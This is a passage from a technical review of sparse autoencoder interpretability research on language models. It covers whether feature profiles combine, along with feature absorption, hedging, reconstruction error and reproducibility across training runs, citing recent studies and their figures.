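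Held-out data is a simpler protection. A researcher chooses features on one part of the data and measures the difference on another, where a difference that arose by chance is unlikely to recur. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes how this can still go wrong when the second part is small. Its experiments used 1,200 sequences, with 60 percent for training the SAE and 20 percent each for choosing and testing features. The twelve features that first looked most selective responded to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for a test. The experiments were therefore limited to concepts that occurred at least 60 times. Ranking features by how often they fired had failed for the opposite reason, since the top token of every feature it returned was "the".

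Relabelling helps when a feature's existing label comes from a different kind of text, but it can reintroduce a confound. To study how OpenAI's models had changed, Jiang and colleagues labelled features by contrasting GPT-5 replies that activated them with GPT-3.5 replies that did not. Such a label could describe any difference between the two models, even one the feature does not respond to. Drawing both sets of examples from the same model would avoid the problem.

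A judge model can then check the label against the texts, as it did for the chatbot comparisons. This catches many bad labels, but it confirms only that a property is more common in one group, so it would have confirmed that good solutions have more boxed answers. The judge also can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in the texts. Kempf and colleagues examined a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both of their methods missed this assumption because it never appeared in the replies they had collected. The methods instead found that the replies were shorter and poorer, which was a real side effect of the training.

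Matched controls can show when a difference that a judge would accept has another explanation. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts by OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Of the 30 attempts that most activated one feature, 29 failed. A feature that only responded to a hard task could produce nearly the same figure, since the robot succeeded in only 12 percent of its attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove. This feature's 30 attempts came from four tasks, which makes that explanation less likely, but comparing failures and successes within each task would be a better test.

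Rogers and colleagues also had a model describe what the robot was doing when such features became active, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active in new video clips. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average. Shuffled descriptions, each assigned to the wrong feature, scored 0.58, which is a fairer baseline than the 0.5 expected by chance. One description, of an open gripper approaching a pot it had not yet grasped, read as plausibly as the others but scored 0.42, well below its shuffled counterpart.

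## Whether the features in a profile add up

Measures of overlap count features one at a time, treating a profile as a set of separate properties. This relies on the second premise, that the features' meanings add up to the meaning a reader gives the whole list. Features can add up in three senses, and SAEs are trained for only one of them. The premise is easy to take for granted because an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together.

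### Three senses of adding up

The first sense concerns directions, which add as vectors. This holds for any SAE, up to the reconstruction error.

A stronger claim is that active sets combine by union. The profile of "yellow shovel" would then contain every feature from "yellow" and every feature from "shovel":

A(yellow shovel) = A(yellow) ∪ A(shovel)

The strongest claim is that meanings combine like a list of properties, so that features labelled "yellow" and "shovel" describe something that is both.

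Even if the activation vectors of two words add up to that of the phrase, the features active on the phrase may not be the union of those active on each word, because the encoder applies a threshold. Suppose the activation for "yellow shovel" were the sum of the activations for the two words, and a feature for garden tools had a threshold of 0.5. If "shovel" contributes 0.7 to the feature's raw output and "yellow" contributes −0.3, the feature is active on "shovel" but not on the sum, where its raw output is 0.4. Another feature with the same threshold might receive 0.3 from each word and be active only on the pair. A language model doesn't have to produce such a sum, since it computes the activation at "shovel" from the whole phrase.

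Even if a phrase's profile is exactly the features of its words combined, the phrase's meaning may not be the sum of the words' meanings. For example, the profile of "toy gun" could contain every feature from "toy" and every feature from "gun", even though a toy gun is not a gun.

Meng and colleagues tried combining meanings directly. Their model writes descriptions of features from their directions, and they gave it two directions at once, each at half the usual strength. It described exhaustion and deadlines with a list, "deadlines and exhaustion", but it described love and coffee as "love of coffee" and river names and overflowing as "river overflow". These are selected examples, and a model trained to write fluent descriptions may have supplied the relation itself, since love and coffee would also fit a first date in a café.

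### Local and compositional codes

Whether the features in a profile add up depends partly on how the model represents combinations. A compositional code has one feature for "the" and another for physics, and both are active on "the" in a physics text. A local code has a single feature for "the" in physics texts. To cover 100 words in 100 contexts, a compositional code needs 200 features, with two active at a time, while a local code needs 10,000, with one active at a time.

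Bricken and colleagues expected something closer to a compositional code and were surprised to find so many features for "the". One explanation they consider is that the model represents "the" and physics separately, but the SAE merges them because merging lowers the penalty on feature strengths. If the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2. A single feature along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, about 1.41.

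The other explanation is that the model itself uses a local code. They think this is true to some extent, because a local code allows sharper predictions. Suppose a feature for "the" and a feature for physics each raise the score of "gauge" as the next token by 1, but the best prediction after "the" in physics text needs a rise of 4. Together the two features raise it by only 2, and strengthening them to reach 4 would also raise "gauge" after "the" in other subjects or after other words in physics.

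In a larger dictionary, the features for "the" predict different next words. The one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for abstract algebra raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". This is consistent with the model using a local code, but an SAE that had merged "the" with a separate algebra feature would produce similar word lists.

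With a local code, unions fail even when no information is lost. For example, when a text moves from cooking to physics, one feature for "the" replaces another, although the word is the same.

### Unions in a toy model

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested unions directly. They began with artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They chose up to 100 nearly perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, one for each concept, and made each activation by adding the directions of randomly selected concepts. They then trained ReLU SAEs on these activations and compared the set of features active for a pair of concepts to the union of the sets active for each concept alone.

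The match was good. Three measures were typically between 0.8 and 1: Jaccard overlap, the share of expected features that appeared, and the share of appearing features that were expected. Dictionaries that were too small mostly lost expected features and rarely added unexpected ones. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, unions failed badly in small dictionaries and became reliable once the dictionary had roughly as many features as there were concepts. With 5,000 concepts, they sometimes became reliable before the dictionary reached that size.

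So an SAE can preserve unions. But the toy model used activations that were sums by construction, so it tests only the SAE, not whether a language model combines concepts this way.

Comparing active sets also gave sensible neighbours among 30,000 snippets of real text. One group consisted of encyclopedia entries that list the meanings of a name. All of them contained "may refer to", but their active sets overlapped most on the names, which were all different.

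### Human categories and typical members

Bolik and colleagues then asked whether overlap between active sets matches human judgements better than the original activations do. They used lists from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They put each word into the sentence "This is a [word].", pooled the word's tokens by union, and grouped the words once by Jaccard overlap and once by the cosine similarity of their original activations.

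The table gives the agreement with human categories at the best layer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Overlap, best SAE | SAEs that beat cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 | 2 of 6 |
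| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 | 0 of 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0 of 1 |

Overlap did better with only 4 of the 35 SAEs. Neither measure captured typicality. When the researchers ranked a category's members by their similarity to its name, the rankings had almost no correlation with human ratings in most categories. Overlap matched the model's own cosine similarities much more closely than it matched the human ratings.

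This is only weak evidence that the features in a profile don't add up. If a model's activations don't place robins closer to "bird" than penguins are, an accurate decomposition of those activations won't either. The test also ignored the features' strengths and rarity. A weighted version might come out differently, since rarity weighting determined whether profiles beat activations in Yang and colleagues' matching tests. The result does show that readable labels don't bring a similarity measure closer to human judgments.

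### What an adjective removes

The more direct test uses phrases such as "yellow shovel". A shovel is no less a shovel for being yellow, so if active sets combine by union, the adjective should add features and remove none. Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns, added up to five compatible adjectives to each and looked only at the features active on the noun. Their measure is the share of the noun's original features that disappear:

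lost-feature rate = |A(noun) \ A(noun with adjectives)| / |A(noun)|

The sign \ means "in the first set but not in the second". Suppose 50 features are active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel." If 15 of them are inactive on "shovel" in "This is a yellow shovel.", the rate is 15/50, or 30 percent. Features active only in the second sentence don't affect the rate, but they lower the Jaccard overlap. If there are 20 of them, the two sets share 35 of 70 distinct features, an overlap of 0.5.

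Real rates were typically between 20 and 60 percent. They rose as the researchers added adjectives. The first adjective usually made the largest difference, and the rise slowed after the second. Rates also tended to rise with layer depth, levelling off in later layers at around 50 percent for a single adjective. Five sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all showed substantial losses.

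A TopK SAE allows only k active features, so once it reaches that limit, each new feature must replace an old one. If k is 100 and adding an adjective activates 20 new features, exactly 20 old ones must drop out. The Gemma SAEs used for the main results have no such limit, so their design doesn't force them to lose features.

Some losses may still be correct. Adding "yellow" moves the noun one position later and separates it from "a", so a feature for nouns directly after an article should switch off, as should one for a particular position in the sentence. These losses count toward the rate just as much as the loss of a feature for tools. A useful baseline would be how many features disappear when the opening words change and the noun phrase stays the same.

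The labels help only a little in telling these cases apart. Lost features had slightly lower label scores than surviving ones, but the ranges overlapped. The losses are therefore good evidence against a simple union of active sets, but much weaker evidence that the model stops representing the noun's properties.

### Where the lost features went

Bolik and colleagues also looked for the lost features in earlier layers by applying the encoder that had shown the loss to each of those layers' activations. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60 percent of the features lost in middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for features lost in early and late layers. In the other models, the share was roughly 40 percent throughout Llama and 80 percent in Mistral, for which few layers had SAEs.

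Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses many of the lost features. That goes further than the evidence, since an active feature may have no effect on later computation. An encoder may also be less reliable on layers it was not trained on. But the result shows that a profile from one layer can miss information detectable a few layers earlier.

They also checked the raw encoder outputs of lost features that had been active earlier. A value near zero means the feature's pattern is weak or absent, while a strongly negative value suggests something is pushing against it. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 percent of these features had values near zero on the noun. In Mistral, almost all were clearly negative, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" includes anything just below the threshold, so some features may have become only slightly weaker,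 even though they drop out of the active set entirely.

One possible cause is interference, as in the garden tools example, where one word's contribution pushes another word's feature below its threshold. To test this, the researchers added random combinations of up to 2,000 feature directions to the noun's activation. In Gemma, positive combinations removed about the same share of features as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers. But losses from real adjectives tended to grow with depth, while losses from random directions did not. Interference probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

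Feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over from a general one, could also remove features. The Gemma SAEs were trained with the Matryoshka method, which is designed to reduce absorption, yet they lost features in much the same pattern as the other SAEs. This is only weak evidence against absorption as the main cause, because the other SAEs belong to different language models.

### Do effects on the output add up?

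Unions compare profiles from different inputs. We can also test whether the features within one profile have separate effects on what the model does. If removing feature A lowers the right answer's score by 2 and removing feature B lowers it by 3, separate effects would add up to a drop of 5 when both are removed. If the drop is only 4, the features interact.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions between features in three language models on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features at one token and removed different combinations of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They fitted formulas to 256 combinations and tested them on 128 others. A formula that only added up single-feature effects ranked the new combinations almost correctly, with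 an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.996.

The SAE's own directions also added up better than random mixtures. The researchers replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the formula without pairs left less variation unexplained for the SAE's features than for the mixtures. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median unexplained variation was 2 percent for the SAE's features and 12 percent for the mixtures.

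Effects added up much less well when new directions were added than when parts of existing activations were removed. Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published feature directions and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the effects of single directions predicted the combined effects with a rank correlation of only 0.587, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.779. This may be because removing part of an activation keeps the model closer to states it normally reaches than adding several directions at once does.

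A reader can therefore be somewhat confident that the strongest features at one token have nearly separate effects on these simple tasks. But even when the effects add up, the features' labels may not combine into an accurate description, and most profiles contain more than 16 features.

### Features that fire together

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found many pairs of features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B that fired together less often than independent features would, and some that fired together more often. Across GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features, such pairs were less common in the larger dictionaries. They then linked features that often fired together and examined the resulting groups by hand.

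One group of features in Gemma fires on "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature fires on all such phrases, while others fire on "one of", "some of" or "all of". The "some" and "all" features both fire on "many of", with "some" stronger, while "all" is stronger on "almost all of". The features do combine, but the same ones can be active on both phrases, so the phrases differ only in how strongly each feature fires.

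A group of GPT-2 features for days of the week shows how a label can mislead. Each day has its own feature, and an eighth looks like a second Tuesday feature when examined alone. Comparing it with the rest of the group shows that it fires on day names whose tokens have no leading space. A profile of the token "Friday" could therefore list both "Friday" and "Tuesday", and someone who added up the labels would wrongly conclude that the text mentions two days.

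Features can also fire together because the text is ambiguous. In "How did you guys meet?", "how" activates a feature for questions, and in "how difficult this issue is" it activates one for degree. In a fragment like "how I train you", which could be a question or a statement, the activation splits between several features. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this split may represent the model's uncertainty. If so, the entries mean "question or degree" rather than "question and degree".

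These cases show that two active features can represent separate properties, a property and a modifier, or competing interpretations. We can't use them to estimate how common each kind is, because they come from a search for groups that made sense.

### Training more atomic features

One response is to train the SAE so that its features overlap less. A feature for Einstein, for instance, might partly combine directions for scientists, Germans and famous people. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises such combinations during training. A second, much smaller SAE tries to rebuild the main SAE's feature directions, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every direction that is easy to rebuild:

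p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

Here d̂_i is the small SAE's reconstruction of direction d_i, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the distance between them grows. The penalty is near 1 when common parts can reconstruct the direction and near 0 when they can't.

On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features, this method reduced the average size of the correlation between two features' firing by 7.5 percent. Label scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6 percent of matched features improved. But squared reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3 percent. Levinson also tried the method on Gemma 2 9B, where label scores rose by 8.6 percent. But the SAEs in that comparison had not finished training, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed.

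The new features separate some meanings, which leaves a reader of the profile with less ambiguity to resolve. An ordinary SAE had one feature for "too", while the new one had separate features for the "too" in "too hot" and the "too" in "me too". In Gemma, the new features separated "cookies" as food from "cookies" as web tracking.

Lower co-occurrence doesn't mean that features add up better. An extreme local code, with one feature for each word-context pair, would have almost no co-occurrence, and its features would never combine. Giving "too" a separate feature for each use moves the dictionary toward such a code. A better test would be to add an adjective or another compatible detail and check whether the new features stay active.

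### Groups as the unit of reading

Another response is to read certain features as a group. In a 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic distinguishes the idea that concepts add as vectors from the idea that each concept is a single direction, which researchers often conflate. A concept could take up a plane, for example, and still add to other concepts. Olah suggests that continuity is a sign of such a concept. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may be more natural to treat the days as one concept with many values than as seven separate concepts.

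Days of the week fit this description. When Clarke and colleagues plotted the strengths of the day features, the days formed a circle in the right order. Language models can use such circles to calculate with days, for example to find the day two days after Saturday.

In an idealised example, the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each has its own feature. Neighbouring directions are then 51 degrees apart. The SAE rebuilds the point on the circle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday by activating both features at a strength of 0.55. Someone who reads the labels separately, without knowing about the circle, finds two days at moderate strength and misses that together they represent a single moment between the two.

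Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes like this, which they call manifolds, for days, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

None of the five SAE designs tested represented these shapes with a small, fixed set of features. Each feature covered part of a shape, and the parts overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade, so a reader would need both kinds to recognise 1987.

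Training encourages this division. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats an SAE as allocating a fixed number of features among concepts to minimise the total error, with common concepts counting for more. A concept with one direction needs only one feature, but for a concept that forms a circle, adding features keeps reducing the error. If a single feature reconstructs each point on the circle, the worst squared error is 19 percent of the squared length with seven evenly spaced features and 5 percent with 14. The SAE may therefore use many features on a common circle that it could have used for rarer concepts.

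Looking for features with similar directions can miss the groups, because features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Looking for features that fire together can also miss them, because features for Monday and Thursday may almost never be active on the same token. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that also links features that exclude each other more than their individual frequencies would predict. On nine features for colours, days and temperature, this model and a simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does recovered the groups more clearly than similarity of direction did.

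Their method also found a group of features they had not looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in science. But they regard grouping features after training as a workaround, since a feature that responds to several concepts can blur the boundaries between groups. Grouping also requires many texts. The profile of "Tuesday" may contain only one of the seven day features, so we can't tell from that profile alone that the other six belong with it.

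## What a dictionary leaves out, splits or merges

The profile of "Tuesday" depends on how a particular SAE divides the days of the week among its features, and another SAE trained on the same activations can give the token a different profile. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The SAEs shared only 30 percent of their features.

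A reader who finds no feature for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. The dictionary may have split the concept across several features, included it in a more specific feature or mixed it into a related one. The concept may also be too rare to have a feature, or be part of the reconstruction error.

### Splitting and recombining

Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, as they did with base64. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". This split does little harm if the reader knows about both features.

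In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary finds canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They took SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added feature reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing that information, and if the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same thing twice.

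Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responds to "make sure". On inputs where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE's profile has no entry for "make sure", so only the higher error suggests that something is missing.

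Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the features of large ones are not always basic. Leask and colleagues describe shapes that are red, green or blue and square, round or triangular. A small dictionary can have one feature for each colour and each shape, while a larger one can have nine features, one for each combination. The sparsity requirement favours the combinations, which may also explain why there are many features for "the". Combining features this way changes how similar two profiles look. A blue square and a blue circle share one of three features in the small dictionary, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, and none in the large one.

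Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE by using a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the first one's 49,152 feature directions. The smaller SAE used about four components per direction and explained 55 percent of the variance. The Einstein feature did break down into scientists, famous people and Germany, but also into astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. Levinson later used a second SAE in the same way during training.

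They conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two small models and doesn't cover dictionaries with millions of features. But the sparsity requirement creates the pressure to combine concepts, so there is little reason to expect that pressure to go away with size.

### Absorption

When a concept splits cleanly, a reader can still find all the parts. Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise seems reliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task where every answer is easy to check. They gave the model a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the activation at "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses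 one direction in the activation, and then found the SAE feature that best matched the probe.

In one SAE, feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with "s". But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but it activates about five times as strongly on this token, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

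The model also relies on this contribution. Removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" part out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption happens because it lets an SAE use fewer active features. The word "short" always starts with "s", so an SAE with separate features for "short" and for "starts with s" must activate both on this word. If it builds the "s" direction into the "short" feature and switches off the general one, it needs only one active feature and reconstructs the activation just as well. In a toy model with four concepts, the SAE learned this arrangement when one concept occurred only together with another, but recovered all four correctly when the concepts occurred independently.

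Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where a single feature clearly takes over and the general feature is completely inactive, so they think it underestimates the problem.

Someone who reads the whole profile has an advantage here over someone who monitors a single feature, because the profile includes the entry for "short" and the reader can infer the first letter from it. But this works only when the label makes the general concept obvious. If a feature for one kind of scam, labeled "gift card codes", had absorbed part of a general feature for deception, few readers would guess that it also stands for deception.

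### Hedging

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few features for two correlated concepts, the feature for one picks up part of the other.

Suppose a dictionary has room for only one feature, and the activations contain two concepts with directions at right angles, each of length 1. The second concept occurs only on tokens that have the first, and on 20 percent of those. If the feature points exactly along the first concept, the average squared error on tokens with that concept is 0.20. Tilting the feature 13 degrees towards the second concept lowers the error to 0.15, because the improvement on tokens with both concepts outweighs the loss on the others. In a toy experiment with these proportions, the trained feature was about a quarter as similar to the second concept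 as to the first, close to the ratio for a 13-degree tilt.

If two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for the first instead includes a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in either case, because this mixing doesn't make the feature fire more often.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to trained dictionaries and continuing the training. If an existing feature's direction included part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. This happened in Gemma 2 2B SAEs of every size from 128 to 65,536 features, but far more in those with 4,096 or fewer. In a separate case, they added a single feature, which responded to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets.

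With absorption, the reader can at least find a more specific entry. A hedged feature appears under its usual label, and the reader can't tell from the profile that its direction is a mixture.

### Rare concepts and common tokens

Many concepts have no feature. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features that includes features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumes each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. He compares the missing features to dark matter and thinks they may be the vast majority, though each matters less because it is rare.

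A dictionary tends to leave out rare concepts because the training loss averages the error over all tokens. A feature useful on one token in ten million therefore reduces the loss by only a ten-thousandth as much as an equally strong feature useful on one in a thousand. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. These could help someone who knows which subject to investigate, but they are less suited to finding out what an arbitrary text contains.

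Dictionaries devote many features to very common tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 Small SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Such a feature adds little to a profile because readers can already see the token.

Their remedy gives the SAE a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

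x̂ = b_d + t + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here t is the vector from the table. The features no longer have to encode the token itself, so more of them can describe its context. Fewer than 5 percent of the features in these SAEs responded strongly to any single token, and the SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs with about 25 percent fewer active features. In a blind rating from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, the features of a TopK SAE averaged 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. The rating covered only 20 features per SAE, and Dooms and Wilhelm call it preliminary. The table frees some room in the dictionary but doesn't directly help with rare concepts.

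### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error is systematic, so a reader can't dismiss it as random noise. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ran them through public SAEs, and used linear regression to predict the errors from the original activations. Depending on the SAE, the regression explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector and 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its size.

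The predictable part of the error suggests that SAEs consistently miss some directions in the activations. Some of these may belong to concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. As the dictionary grew with L0 fixed, the rest of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers of both Gemma models. If that trend continues, no dictionary will be large enough to remove it. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

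The error also varies from token to token, and different SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a much larger SAE's errors well by multiplying a small SAE's errors by a constant. So if a profile leaves out an unusually large part of an activation, a larger dictionary will probably help less than one might hope. Dooms and Wilhelm found that GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct uncommon tokens less accurately than common ones, so profiles may be least complete on unusual words.

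Even when the regression predicts the error, its output is another list of unlabeled numbers, so a reader can't tell from it which concepts are missing.

### What stays the same across training runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features are reproducible. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. They call features stable if they reappear in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if they reappear in at most 5 percent.

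The result depends on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct activations less well. JumpReLU SAEs can reconstruct them as well as TopK SAEs with a third as many unstable features, but they need more active features per token. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. In a TopK SAE with 64 active features per token, about 8 percent of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

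Individual unstable features matter less than stable ones. They fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features, and their labels more often describe punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their lower frequency.

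The unstable features are not just noise, however, because the directions that best summarise those of one run also summarise those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial activations in which 80 concepts had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of features can describe a plane equally well. The same could happen with the circle of weekdays, where a reader would find different features in each SAE run although the model's representation of the day hadn't changed.

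The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, even the smallest training sets gave reconstructions that preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference. But under a strict one-to-one match, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2 percent of its features with the reference when trained on 5 million tokens and 29 percent when trained on 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28 to 47 percent over the same range.

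In one loosely matched pair, the smaller run's feature was labeled as cancer and other medical topics, while its counterpart in the reference was labeled as mathematical expressions and code. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the entries in a profile would still appear after retraining. The missing data may not explain the whole gap, since Paulo and Belrose found large differences between runs on identical data.

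These studies suggest that the reconstruction is the most reproducible part of a profile, followed by the space that a group of features covers, and then the individual features. The studies compare only dictionaries, and the conclusions people draw from them may be more robust than any single entry. For example, two readers using different dictionaries could see different sets of Arabic features and both correctly conclude that the text is in Arabic. A reader can check whether a conclusion holds by repeating the reading with a different SAE.

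### Sensitivity and specificity

How much a feature's absence means also depends on its sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when its concept is present. Anthropic contrasts this with specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires, which statisticians usually call precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are about brains, and a brain feature fires on 40 passages, 36 of them about brains. Its specificity is 90 percent and its sensitivity is 36 percent. A reader can put some trust in this feature when it fires but learns little when it doesn't.

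Turner, Jermyn and Batson measured the sensitivity of well-known features from Claude 3 Sonnet in the same July 2024 notes from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens to each of four concepts, from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare for a useful result, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. A feature counted as detecting the concept if it fired anywhere in the snippet.

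The well-known features were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain science feature missed a passage about the growth of nerve fibres through scar tissue, and the transit feature missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines. Other features were more sensitive, but some were less specific. The feature active on the most brain science snippets seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people.

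Several features together covered much more. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain science feature did not. When the researchers plotted the 50 most responsive features for each topic, different groups of features were active on different kinds of snippets. Arabic script, a much narrower topic, showed the same pattern, which is a good reason to read many features at once.

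Some of the 50 features may have little to do with the topic, because a 128-token snippet gives a common feature many chances to fire. The feature that responded most to transit snippets had no clear interpretation. The researchers also could not explain all the clear cases with interpretable features, and they suggest that the dictionary may lack part of what Claude knows about these topics.

### How much the remedies help

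Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the first few features to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

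L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. Their example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". With 1,000 features, the general feature has stopped firing on "Lily", which now has its own feature. Matryoshka training discourages this gap, because the smallest set can't rely on a "Lily" feature that comes later in the dictionary.

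Matryoshka SAEs clearly reduce absorption, but their reconstruction is slightly worse. Their inner sets are also small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner sets less weight in the loss. Giving each set about 75 percent of the weight of the next larger one worked best on several benchmarks for Gemma 2 2B, though both absorption and hedging remained. Matryoshka SAEs also lost features when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns.

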